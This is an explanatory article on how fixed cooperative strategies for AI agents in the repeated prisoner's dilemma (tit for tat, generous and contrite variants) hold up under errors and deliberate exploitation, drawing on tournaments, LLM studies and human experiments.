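# How well fixed cooperative strategies for AI agents withstand errors and exploitation

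## Repeated games, errors and what it means to fix a strategy

The repeated prisoner's dilemma models cooperation between two parties who meet many times and could each gain, in any one meeting, by letting the other down. Game theorists have applied it to people, firms, states and animals since the 1950s. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, which are programs that act for a user or a company with little supervision. A developer can give such an agent a fixed cooperative strategy, which does not change during deployment but may react to what the other player does. The agent may then meet another player with a fixed strategy, or an adaptive counterpart, which changes its own strategy to raise its payoff through reasoning, learning or further training.

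### One round and many

Suppose the purchasing agents of two firms can each send the other an honest forecast of demand. The forecast helps the firm that receives it, but the sender loses some bargaining power. Sending it counts as cooperating (C), withholding it counts as defecting (D), and both agents choose at the same time. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
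|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs have standard names: the temptation T = 5 for a lone defector, the reward R = 3 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for a lone cooperator. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore dominates, and two players who both reason this way earn 1 each when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way.

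Repeating the game can give players a reason to cooperate, but only if they do not know which round is the last. In a known last round, neither player has future payoffs to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people who play long games of known length behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the final few rounds. John Nash, commenting on the first experiment with the game in 1950, distinguished games of fixed length from games with a fixed chance of ending. The usual model is of the second kind. After each round, another follows with continuation probability δ, so the average length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Some papers report the ending probability, 1 − δ, instead. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, also include an interest rate in δ, because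 a payoff next year is worth less than the same payoff today.

How large must δ be? Take tit for tat, the rule that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, and a player who has been cooperating with it. A single defection earns that player 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round tit for tat defects in return, and the player, now cooperating again, gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. After that both are back to mutual cooperation. The next round happens only with probability δ, so the defection fails to pay when

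2 ≤ 3δ, that is, δ ≥ 2/3.

A game at this threshold lasts three rounds on average. Defecting forever is less tempting. The player collects 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is no better than 3 every round once δ reaches 1/2. This is also the threshold for grim trigger, a rule that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Grim trigger can therefore deter defection in shorter games than tit for tat can, as long as neither player makes a mistake.

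Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Every submitted program played every other, and programs were ranked by average score. Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat won both times, in fields of 14 and then 63. In the second tournament, Axelrod set the chance of a game ending after each move at 0.00346, so δ was far above 2/3. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used the surviving Fortran code to rerun the event 25,000 times, and tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns. The field suited tit for tat because the average cooperation rate was 75%, but it lost its lead when the researchers flipped 1% of moves at random.

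### Writing a rule down

Many of the rules in this literature look back only one round. A memory-one strategy is a list of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round, with the player's own move first. CD, for instance, means "I cooperated and the other player defected". The opening move needs a separate entry. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, list these among their examples:

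| Rule | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tit for tat and grim trigger differ in one entry. After defecting against a cooperator, tit for tat goes back to cooperating and grim trigger keeps defecting.

Errors are easy to add to this notation. If each player's move flips with probability ε, an intended chance p of cooperating becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). At ε = 0.01, every 1 in the table becomes 0.99 and every 0 becomes 0.01. Two such players move among the four outcomes with fixed probabilities, and the long-run share of each outcome determines their average payoffs. Even at this small ε, two grim-trigger players both cooperate in only about 0.5% of rounds in a very long game. While both are cooperating, there is about a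 2% chance per round that at least one of them slips. After that, only a simultaneous slip by both can restore mutual cooperation, and the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 per round.

### Two kinds of error

That calculation assumes an execution error, in which a player's intended move flips and both players see the move actually made. For example, one of the purchasing agents tries to send its forecast, the tool call fails, and both agents' logs show that no forecast arrived. In a perception error, a player makes the move it intended but the other player misreads it. The forecast arrives, but the receiving agent takes a cautious phrase in the covering message for a refusal. As Szabó and Fáth note, the players then keep different records of the same game. This matters for any rule that depends on who defected first, because the players may disagree about who did. A tool call that fails silently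 has the same effect, because the sender's log shows a forecast that the receiver never got.

Models also differ in which moves can go wrong. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) flips each player's move, whether cooperation or defection, with a probability of 10%, so about one round in five contains at least one error. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a study of cooperation through reputation, lets only cooperation fail, for example because a player lacks the resources to help. This second kind of error is probably closer to a failed tool call, which can easily stop an agent from sending a forecast but will rarely make it send one by accident.

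### Three meanings of "hardcoded"

An agent's cooperation can be "hardcoded" in three different ways. The simplest is a program that a person wrote. Rapoport's tit for tat survives as a short Fortran function that returns the opponent's previous move. The philosopher Peter Danielson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, treats any strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player, rather than an intention that a player forms during the game. Given the same history, the program makes the same move or chooses among moves with the same probabilities, so any theorem about the rule also applies to the agent. Bugs are the exception. Knight and colleagues found that an entry in one of Axelrod's tournaments failed to reset a counter, so its play could depend on the compiler and on earlier matches.

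A developer can also have a language model write the strategy once and then freeze it. Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe strategies in plain language, used ChatGPT-4o to turn the descriptions into Python, and checked the code by hand. For each model and prompt style, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The resulting code is as fixed as Rapoport's, and a user can inspect and test it before deployment. However, a result about "cooperative strategies" describes one batch of 25 programs, and another model or prompt would have produced a different batch. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a later test with newer models, in which the aggressive strategies from Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated with one another 41% of the time and those from GPT-5.4 Mini less than 1% of the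 time.

In the loosest sense, a fixed strategy is a disposition that comes from training or from a prompt and can be observed only as a live model plays. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each of five models for an opening move and for its next move after every possible outcome of the last round, 50 times per question. From the answers they inferred a memory-one strategy for each model. The strategies depended on the wording of the prompt. Under a prompt that mentioned only "several rounds", Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated in 13 of 50 trials after the other player had exploited it. When the prompt stated a probability of ending after each round, the same model played grim trigger. Adding one sentence that told the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible moved all five to defection. The disposition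 may also change with a new version of a model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between generations as well as between providers.

Evidence about one kind of rule therefore need not carry over to another. A proof about tit for tat covers any program that plays it, but not a model whose strategy changes with the wording of the prompt. Even a carefully elicited rule can miss part of what a live model does. Pal and colleagues inferred a memory-one strategy for GPT-5 that cooperates after mutual cooperation. But in games of exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round every time, which a memory-one rule cannot express because it does not depend on the round number. A model's poor live play is likewise weak evidence about the code it would write. Willis and colleagues had models write whole strategies partly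 because earlier work had found that models choosing one move at a time missed patterns as simple as an opponent copying them. Many of the strategies they wrote contained working code to detect simple patterns.

### How successful strategies spread

So far we have considered a single rule playing against a given opponent. Over a longer period, the mix of strategies in use will also change, and evolutionary game theory has two standard ways to model this.

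Replicator dynamics describes how the share of each strategy changes in a very large population. A strategy's share x changes at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is the strategy's average payoff and f̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. Strategies that earn more than the average therefore gain share, and those that earn less lose share. Payoffs change as the shares change. For example, always defect does well while there are unconditional cooperators to exploit, but it earns less as they disappear.

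The Moran process models small populations, where chance alone can produce a winner. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, 12 players all play one another and add up their payoffs. The simulation then picks one player with a probability proportional to its total and replaces another player, picked at random, with a copy of it. This repeats until only one type is left. If payoffs made no difference, a type that starts with 4 of the 12 places would take over in a third of runs, and a single newcomer among N players would do so with probability 1/N. Only a share of wins clearly above this baseline points to an advantage. Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations per condition, so chance could shift a share of one third by about five percentage points either way.

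The mathematics can apply to AI agents even though they do not reproduce. Baek and colleagues note that strategies can spread through imitation and learning as well as reproduction, and Willis and colleagues interpret their simulation as a system in which new entrants favour whatever has already succeeded. Among deployed agents, copying a strategy represents a user switching to an agent that earns more, or a firm adopting a competitor's more profitable settings. This is a simplification, because users also choose by price and habit, and a provider can change thousands of agents with one update, whereas the Moran process replaces one player at a time. Szabó and Fáth caution that social and economic applications may require other rules of adjustment.

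A fixed cooperative rule can be judged separately on recovery, exploitation and survival. Recovery is whether, and how quickly, the players return to mutual cooperation after an accidental defection. Always cooperate does very well here because it never answers a mistake with a defection. Exploitation is how much an opponent can take from the rule, especially an adaptive opponent that has worked out what the rule is. Always cooperate does as badly as possible on this measure, because a constant defector earns 5 from it in every round and leaves it with 0. Survival is whether the rule stays in use when users copy whatever earns more. A rule can resist exploitation and still not survive. No opponent can exploit always defect, but in a long game against tit-for-tat players it earns little more than 1 a round while they earn 3 from one another, so its users would have good reason to switch.

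## How one error undoes tit for tat, and how much generosity repairs it

Tit for tat loses only one round to a constant defector, but when two tit-for-tat players meet, one mistaken defection can lower both players' scores for the rest of a long game. A little forgiveness repairs most of this damage, but too much gives the other player a reason to defect on purpose. Game theorists have worked out how forgiving a player can be before that happens.

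### After one accidental defection

Suppose the two firms' purchasing agents both play tit for tat. In round 2, agent A tries to send its forecast, but the tool call fails.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | |
| 2 | D | C | 5, 0 | A's call fails |
| 3 | C | D | 0, 5 | |
| 4 | D | C | 5, 0 | |
| 5 | D | D | 1, 1 | A's call fails again |
| 6 | D | D | 1, 1 | |

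From round 3 the agents take turns defecting because each copies the other's last move, and each earns an average of 2.5 a round instead of 3. In round 5, A was due to cooperate while B defected, but the second failure makes A defect too. Each agent then copies the other's defection, so both keep defecting and earn 1 a round.

A second error can restore cooperation. If B had sent its forecast in round 5 by mistake, both agents would have cooperated in that round and in every later one until the next error. When errors flip cooperation and defection equally often, two tit-for-tat players in a very long game spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. Their average payoff is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would earn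 the same.

Rarer errors slow the drift but do not change where it ends. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) describes this as a drastic deterioration at arbitrarily low noise levels.

Two changes to the model make the outcome worse. In the first, only cooperation can fail, as with most tool calls. No accident then restores cooperation, so the pair ends in permanent mutual defection and earns 1 a round. In the second, which Neill (2001) studied in *Optimality Under Noise*, the players take turns to act, as two agents exchanging messages often would. A single error then leads two tit-for-tat players straight into mutual defection, because each responds to a defection it has just seen. If errors can also turn defection into cooperation, the pair spends about half of a long game cooperating and half defecting, for an average close to 2 a round.

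### The long-run rate of cooperation

Tit for tat and its more forgiving relatives can be analyzed together because they differ only in q, the probability of cooperating after the other player defects. They all cooperate after the other player cooperates. Tit for tat has q = 0, always cooperate has q = 1, and the rules in between are versions of generous tit for tat.

With execution errors at rate ε, the rule cooperates with probability 1 − ε after the other player cooperates. After the other player defects, it cooperates with probability

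q' = q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε.

The term q(1 − ε) covers forgiveness carried out as intended, and the term (1 − q)ε covers a retaliation that misfires. Now let two copies of the rule play each other, and let x be the long-run share of rounds in which each of them cooperates. This share must reproduce itself from one round to the next, so

x = (1 − ε)x + q'(1 − x), which gives x = q'/(ε + q').

For tit for tat, q' equals ε, and x is 1/2 at any positive error rate. Each player's move depends only on the other's previous move, so the two moves in a round are statistically independent. Both players therefore cooperate in a fraction x² of rounds. The average payoff is 3x² + 5x(1 − x) + (1 − x)², which simplifies to 1 + 3x − x² and is again 2.25 at x = 1/2.

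By the same equation, two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating have a cooperation rate of 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2ε)^t in round t. At an error rate of ε = 1%, cooperation falls to about 75% by round 34 and 57% by round 100. At ε = 0.1%, it takes nearly 350 rounds to fall to 75%. The decline matters much less in short games, since two agents that meet ten times with a 1% error rate have only about an 18% chance of seeing any error. The collapse of tit for tat is therefore mainly a problem in long relationships, where cooperation is also worth most.

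### What generosity repairs

A positive q ends the alternation because each retaliation now has some chance of not happening. After one accidental defection, the players defect a further (1 − q)/q times on average before one of them forgives. That is nine further defections at q = 0.1 and two at q = 1/3. (The player who made the mistake can also end the exchange, by accepting the punishment without striking back, which is the idea behind contrite tit for tat.)

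The table compares how much the rule gains from generosity when it plays a copy of itself with how much it loses from generosity when the other player always defects. The last two columns assume no errors.

| q | Cooperation and payoff, ε = 1% | Cooperation and payoff, ε = 10% | Rule's payoff against always defect | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 50%, 2.25 | 50%, 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
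| 0.1 | 92%, 2.91 | 64%, 2.52 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 97%, 2.97 | 79%, 2.74 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 99%, 2.99 | 90%, 2.89 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

When errors are rare, a little generosity recovers most of the points that tit for tat loses to them. At ε = 1%, raising q from 0 to 0.1 recovers 0.66 of the 0.75 points lost, but increases losses against a constant defector by 0.1 points a round. Raising q further to 1/3 recovers only another 0.06 points and increases losses against the defector by another 0.23. At ε = 10%, the larger q is more useful because new errors occur while the players are still recovering from old ones.

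If errors can only turn cooperation into defection, q' becomes q(1 − ε). Two players with q = 1/3 then still cooperate 97% of the time at ε = 1% and 75% of the time at ε = 10%, whereas cooperation under tit for tat falls to zero. Misreadings are slightly easier to repair than failed moves, because a player who misreads a move as a defection may forgive it immediately. With a 1% rate of perception errors and q = 1/3, the pair cooperates about 98% of the time. The players don't need to agree on who defected first, so the rule still works when their records differ.

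A generous player can restore mutual cooperation even when its opponent is less generous. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves this for some pairs of rules that sustain mutual cooperation once they reach it and give the other player no reason to break it. Such a rule is generous if it has some chance of cooperating after the other player defects, whether or not it defected in the same round. When a generous rule plays tit for tat or another generous rule, play can settle only into mutual cooperation. Generosity can fail against grim trigger, which never returns to cooperation however often the other player forgives.

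The benefits are uneven, however. When a player with q = 1/3 meets a tit-for-tat player at ε = 1%, both cooperate about 95% of the time, but the generous player earns 2.92 and the tit-for-tat player 2.97, because the generous player bears most of the loss in restoring cooperation.

### How much generosity is safe

A forgiving rule invites deliberate defections that look like accidents. Consider an opponent who has been cooperating with a generous player, defects once, and then returns to cooperation. As against tit for tat, the defection gains 2 and retaliation in the next round costs 3, but the generous player retaliates only with probability 1 − q. The defection fails to pay when

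2 ≤ 3δ(1 − q), that is, q ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ).

In very long games δ is close to 1, and the limit is 1/3.

An opponent might also defect in every round, earning 5 in the first and an average of 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q in each later one. These payoffs are no better than 3 a round as long as q ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ), which approaches 1/2 in very long games. Constant defection is easier to deter because the defector faces retaliation repeatedly, while an occasional defector faces it at most once for each gain.

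| δ | Average length in rounds | Largest q that deters a one-off defection | Largest q that deters constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | Very long | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

At δ = 2/3, only tit for tat still deters a one-off defection. A developer who fixes q before deployment usually does not know how long each relationship will last, and a q that is safe over hundreds of rounds is too generous for a game of four rounds. Choosing a low q reduces this risk and sacrifices little cooperation if errors are rare. At ε = 1%, even q = 0.11 gives long-run cooperation of about 92%.

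For other payoffs in very long games, the same two comparisons give the general formula

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The limit on q is 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) for a one-off defection and (R − P)/(T − P) for constant defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit for a one-off defection is lower. The limit for constant defection becomes the lower one when mutual defection is not much worse than mutual cooperation. If P were 2.5 instead of 1, for example, the largest safe q would be 0.2.

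The formula comes from Molander's 1985 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it gives generous players the highest score with each other that is possible without letting "stingy" rules, which mix tit for tat with defection, do better against them than tit for tat does. (The Encyclopedia puts the value for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 at 25%, but its own formula yields 1/3.)

Molander concluded that a player can add this generosity without risking exploitation. This is true in the sense that a well-informed opponent has no reason to defect. At q = 1/3, a constant defector earns 2.33 a round, when it could have earned 3 by cooperating. But the generous player earns only 0.67 a round against that defector, less than the 1 it would have earned by defecting throughout. The limit on q therefore protects a user against opponents that respond to incentives, but does little against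 one that defects out of habit, by design or because of a bug.

More frequent errors make forgiveness more valuable, but they also further reduce the amount a player can safely offer, because they make punishment less reliable. An opponent who defects may escape retaliation by luck, and one who cooperates may suffer a defection anyway. Repeating the calculation for a one-off defection in a very long game, with errors on both sides, gives a largest safe q of about 0.325 at ε = 1% and 0.23 at ε = 10%. Above an error rate of roughly 22%, even tit for tat fails to deter a one-off defection.

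Other sources also report that generosity stops helping when errors become very common. The Encyclopedia notes that as the error rate approaches one half, tit for tat becomes indistinguishable from random play, and the best reply to random play is to always defect. It also cites a simulation by Peter Kollock in which stingy strategies beat forgiving ones at high error rates, although critics later objected that his set of strategies was not representative.

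*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* reports a similar pattern for a different source of mistakes. Crosstalk occurs when a player's experience with one opponent affects its behaviour towards another, which could happen to an agent that shares memory across conversations. Without crosstalk, the q that gives a group of cooperators the largest advantage over a single constant defector is 0, which is tit for tat. As crosstalk increases, this best q first rises and then falls, while the most generous q that still holds off the defector falls.

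Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached Molander's value of q by a different method in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992). According to the Encyclopedia, they simulated populations of rules that respond only to the other player's last move, each with its own chance of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. To represent unavoidable error, they excluded rules that responded with certainty. Most of their simulations ended with something close to always defect. The result changed when the starting population included a rule very close to tit for tat. Defectors first spread by exploiting the most generous players, but once few of those were left, the rule close to tit for tat recovered. After the defectors had gone, more forgiving rules overtook it because they earned more from one another. The rule closest to Molander's generous tit for tat took over, and it eliminated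 other strategies that the researchers later introduced at 1% of the population.

### Waiting for a second defection

Tit for two tats is more predictable than generous tit for tat, which forgives at random. It cooperates unless the other player has defected in both of the last two rounds, so a single accident provokes no retaliation. If two copies play each other and one slips twice in a row, the other defects once and both return to cooperation. At ε = 1% they earn about 2.99 a round, almost exactly what two unconditional cooperators would earn.

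An opponent who knows that a player uses tit for two tats can exploit it by defecting every other round. The strategy retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it always cooperates with this opponent, however long the game lasts. The opponent's payoff alternates between 5 and 3, averaging 4, while the payoff for tit for two tats alternates between 0 and 3, averaging 1.5.

Against generous tit for tat with q = 1/3, the same opponent earns 5 when it defects. When it cooperates in the following round, the generous player forgives the defection only a third of the time, so the opponent earns 1 on average. Its overall average is 3, the same as it would earn by cooperating throughout. The opponent is therefore indifferent between the two, so a cautious developer would set q slightly lower.

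The table gives long-run payoffs, with errors only in the row for a copy of the same rule.

| Opponent | Generous tit for tat (q = 1/3) | Its opponent | Tit for two tats | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the same rule, ε = 1% | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Always defect | 0.67 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Defects every other round | 2.17 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 4.00 |

Tit for two tats does better than generous tit for tat against a constant defector. It cooperates for two rounds and then defects for as long as the other player does, whereas generous tit for tat keeps cooperating from time to time and loses each time it does. Which rule suits an agent depends on whether it is more likely to meet crude defectors or opponents that search for weaknesses. Axelrod calculated that tit for two tats would have won his first tournament if anyone had entered it. In the second tournament it did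 much worse than tit for tat, because several programs exploited its tolerance of single defections.

Considering more than one past move does not in itself weaken a strategy. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) shows that, for every memory length, some rules cooperate fully with their own copies and leave the other player no reason to deviate. Tit for two tats does give the other player a reason to deviate, because it never punishes an isolated defection.

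### Tournaments with errors

The calculations above pair a rule with one known opponent at a time, but a deployed agent will probably meet a mixture. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a computer tournament like Axelrod's but added noise, which left players unsure what the others had done. Tit for tat performed rather poorly. The effective strategies were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their opponents did.

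In a tournament by Christian Donninger, described in the Encyclopedia, each move had a 10% chance of being altered. Tit for tat finished sixth out of 21, behind tit for two tats and two versions of Downing, a program that estimates how responsive its opponent has been and plays accordingly. Downing had ranked near the bottom third in both of Axelrod's error-free tournaments, so forgiving programs were not the only ones to benefit from errors.

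When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with 1% of moves flipped, the average cooperation rate fell by ten percentage points to 65%. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, a little below average, while tit for tat cooperated 70%. In general, strategies that cooperated less than their opponents did better, the reverse of what Bendor and colleagues had found.

The difference probably comes from which programs were playing. The entrants who wrote the 63 original programs expected no errors, and Knight and colleagues acknowledge that many would have added error correction had they known. When the other programs handle mistakes badly, a forgiving player has few chances to restore cooperation, and a less cooperative strategy may be able to exploit some of them. Otto Borufsen's entry, one of the original 63, did have a mechanism for escaping alternating defections, and it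 finished tenth with errors, ahead of tit for tat.

Generosity does little harm in a cooperative field without errors. Knight and colleagues also enlarged Axelrod's field with strategies from a later tournament and ran it error-free, with an average cooperation rate of about 73%. Generous tit for tat, which forgave a third of defections (q = 0.33), came third with 2.819 points a round, and tit for tat came fourth with 2.812. The gap of 0.007 is too small to show that generosity is an advantage there.

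These tournaments support modest forgiveness but do not establish the best amount. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* analyses the problem more generally and explains why a single ranking cannot determine that amount. Uncertainty about what the other player did creates a sharp trade-off between cooperating and being hard to exploit, and the value of each depends on the opponents.

### How people respond to errors

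Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, raised a related objection to computer tournaments. Most of the programs are variants of reciprocity, but real people may be more exploitative, and generosity could then backfire. To test this, they had 205 participants play against a computer program that posed as another person, and analysed the results of 184.

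In each of 53 rounds, the participant and the program could each give away up to ten coins, and every coin was worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. The program followed one of two fixed rules: tit for tat, which returned as many coins as it had just received, or a generous rule, which returned one more, up to ten. In the conditions with noise, the computer removed two coins from a player's gift in eight rounds, and only the giver learned of the change. Participants knew that such changes could happen.

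| Program's rule | Average coins given, no noise | Average coins given, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 7.63 | 4.60 to 5.47 |
| Tit for tat plus one coin | 6.77 | 6.30 to 6.81 |

The ranges cover three conditions, in which noise affected the participant's gifts, the program's gifts or both. Noise sharply reduced giving to the tit-for-tat program but had no significant effect on giving to the generous one. Participants also rated the tit-for-tat program as less kind and more selfish when there was noise, although it followed the same rule.

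This is fairly direct evidence of how a fixed rule fares against people who could adapt to it. On average, the participants did not take advantage of the extra coin. However, that coin was a small concession, the money was hypothetical apart from tickets in a prize draw, and the noise only made gifts smaller. The result is weak evidence about opponents who have more at stake or are better at finding weaknesses.

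In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber let people choose their own strategies. Their 384 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another. After each round, the game continued with probability δ = 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. In the main treatments, the computer flipped each move with probability 1/8, and other treatments used 1/16 or no errors. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move but not when it had changed the other player's. Cooperating cost a player c and gave the other player b, and the ratio b/c ranged from 1.5 to 4.

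In the noisy treatments whose payoffs could sustain cooperation, participants cooperated in 63–77% of rounds immediately after the other player's first defection, compared with 13–42% in comparable games without noise. Some of the games without noise came from earlier experiments with different payoffs, so the cleanest comparison is among the treatments at b/c = 4. In those, participants cooperated after a first defection 42% of the time without errors, 77% at an error rate of 1/16 and 66% at 1/8. Many of them said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

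When people played short games at b/c = 4, overall cooperation was 78% without errors and 82% when errors flipped one move in sixteen, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cooperation dropped to 59% when errors flipped one move in eight.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies best explained participants' choices in each treatment, and the forgiveness they found looked more like tit for two tats than generous tit for tat. At b/c = 4 and an error rate of 1/8, about 20% of participants played tit for two tats and 7% played tit for tat. Others waited for two or three rounds with a defection, then punished for longer or permanently. Even when the estimates allowed for random forgiveness, most of the leniency came from strategies with a longer memory.

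A constant q as high as the rate at which participants let a first defection pass would not have been safe. With these payoffs, a one-off defection brings no gain only if q ≤ 1 − c/(δ(1 − 2ε)b). At an error rate of 1/8, the limit is 24% for b/c = 2, 39% for 2.5 and 62% for 4. Participants let a first defection pass 63%, 67% and 66% of the time in those treatments, which was safe only because a second defection was more likely to be punished. At b/c = 1.5 no positive q meets the condition, which fits the researchers' own analysis that always defect is the only equilibrium there.

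Tit for two tats was also exploitable in these games, as Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that a player who alternated between defection and cooperation would have done better against it than another tit-for-two-tats player at every payoff they used. They found no significant share of participants playing that way, but their method could miss strategies used by fewer than about 5% of players. In the treatments that could sustain cooperation, between 14% and 23% of participants always defected, and that strategy did poorly when most others cooperated conditionally. Lenient strategies were among the successful ones because few people tried to exploit them. An agent cannot count on that when its opponents are trained to maximise their own payoff.

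A player who could tell accidents from deliberate defections would not need to forgive at random or wait for a second offence. *Its the thought that counts* (2015) reports an experiment in which participants could see what the other player had intended as well as what had happened. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without noise. Most participants responded only to the intention and used simpler strategies with shorter memories. When cooperation was very profitable, some also forgave attempted defections that had accidentally turned out well. Two purchasing agents could give each other similar evidence of intent by sharing tool-call logs that show a failed attempt to send the forecast, as long as neither can forge an entry.

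## Contrition: accepting punishment for one's own mistakes

Under contrite tit for tat, a player who defects by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation instead of answering it with a second defection. The player still retaliates against unprovoked defections. The rule requires a record of each player's moves, but no evidence of their intentions.

### Good and bad standing

The economist Robert Sugden proposed the rule in his 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. The anthropologist Robert Boyd took it up in 1989, in a paper on how mistakes can make cooperation stable. The rule gives each player a standing, which is either good or bad, and both players start in good standing. A player loses it by defecting when the rule called for cooperation, and regains it by cooperating. In each round, a contrite player follows three steps:

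1. Defect if your own standing is good and the other player's is bad. Otherwise cooperate.
2. After the moves, give good standing to any player who cooperated.
3. Let a player who defected keep good standing only if, before the round, its own standing was good and the other player's was bad. Otherwise give it bad standing.

A justified punishment therefore leaves the punisher in good standing. An unprovoked defection does not, whether it was deliberate or accidental.

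An agent has to store the two standings, which take up only two bits. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, point out that no fixed number of past moves can replace them. If a log of the last hundred rounds shows two players taking turns to defect, either player's defections could be the offences and the other's the punishments. Which is which depends on who defected first, and that may have happened before the log begins. An agent that trims its history to save space should keep the current standings.

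### Recovery from a failed move

Suppose both purchasing agents now play contrite tit for tat, and A's tool call fails in round 2. Both logs show that no forecast arrived.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) | Standing afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | good, good |
| 2 | D (failed call) | C | 5, 0 | bad, good |
| 3 | C | D | 0, 5 | good, good |
| 4 | C | C | 3, 3 | good, good |

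Because of the mistake, each agent earns 5 points instead of 6 over rounds 2 and 3. If A's call fails again in round 3, A remains in bad standing, B punishes it once more in round 4, and cooperation resumes in round 5. Recovery does not depend on a lucky second error, so the rule also works when errors can only turn cooperation into defection.

B doesn't gain by departing from this sequence, and A gains only if δ is below 1/3. If B forgave A in round 3, B would earn 3 instead of 5, and A would cooperate in round 4 either way. If A defected again instead of accepting the punishment, A would earn 1 instead of 0 but would only postpone the punishment.

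A constant defector also earns exactly as much against contrite tit for tat as against tit for tat. Contrite tit for tat loses the first round and then defects for the rest of the game, because its own standing stays good and the defector's stays bad. The deterrent against a one-off defection is also the same, and works whenever δ is at least 2/3. A generous player has to forgive less in shorter games to keep that deterrent, whereas contrite tit for tat has no such setting to adjust.

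Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, a bachelor's seminar paper from Delft University of Technology, compared the two approaches under execution errors. For each rule that an exploiter could profit from, Timmermans raised T and R together until exploitation no longer paid. Some generous rules needed such an increase, depending on how forgiving they were and how common errors were, whereas contrite tit for tat never did. The analysis covered only opponents that try to exploit a rule, and left out more cooperative newcomers that might spread and make a population easier to exploit later. (The simulations put contrite tit for tat about level with a rule that forgives 20% of defections, which is lower than a direct calculation from the three steps above.)

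### When the players' records differ

Contrition works much less well when an agent misreads the other's move. In the next example, both agents cooperate in round 2, but A mistakes B's cautious covering message for a refusal. Each agent now keeps its own record of the standings.

| Round | A | B | A's record afterwards | B's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | both good | both good |
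| 2 | C | C (A reads D) | B bad | both good |
| 3 | D | C | both good | A bad |
| 4 | C | D | B bad | both good |
| 5 | D | C | both good | A bad |

A records its defection in round 3 as a justified punishment, but B records it as an unprovoked offence and punishes it in round 4. A then records that punishment as a new offence. Neither agent ever records itself as in bad standing, so neither accepts punishment. Boerlijst and colleagues show that one misreading leads to alternating defections, with an average payoff of (T + S)/2, or 2.5.

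A second misreading can make things worse by starting a run of mutual defection. Suppose B misreads A's cooperation in round 4 as another defection. Each agent now records itself as good and the other as bad, so both defect in round 5. Each counts its own defection as justified and the other's as a further offence, so the run continues until another error interrupts it. Two agents that misread each other in the same round start such a run immediately.

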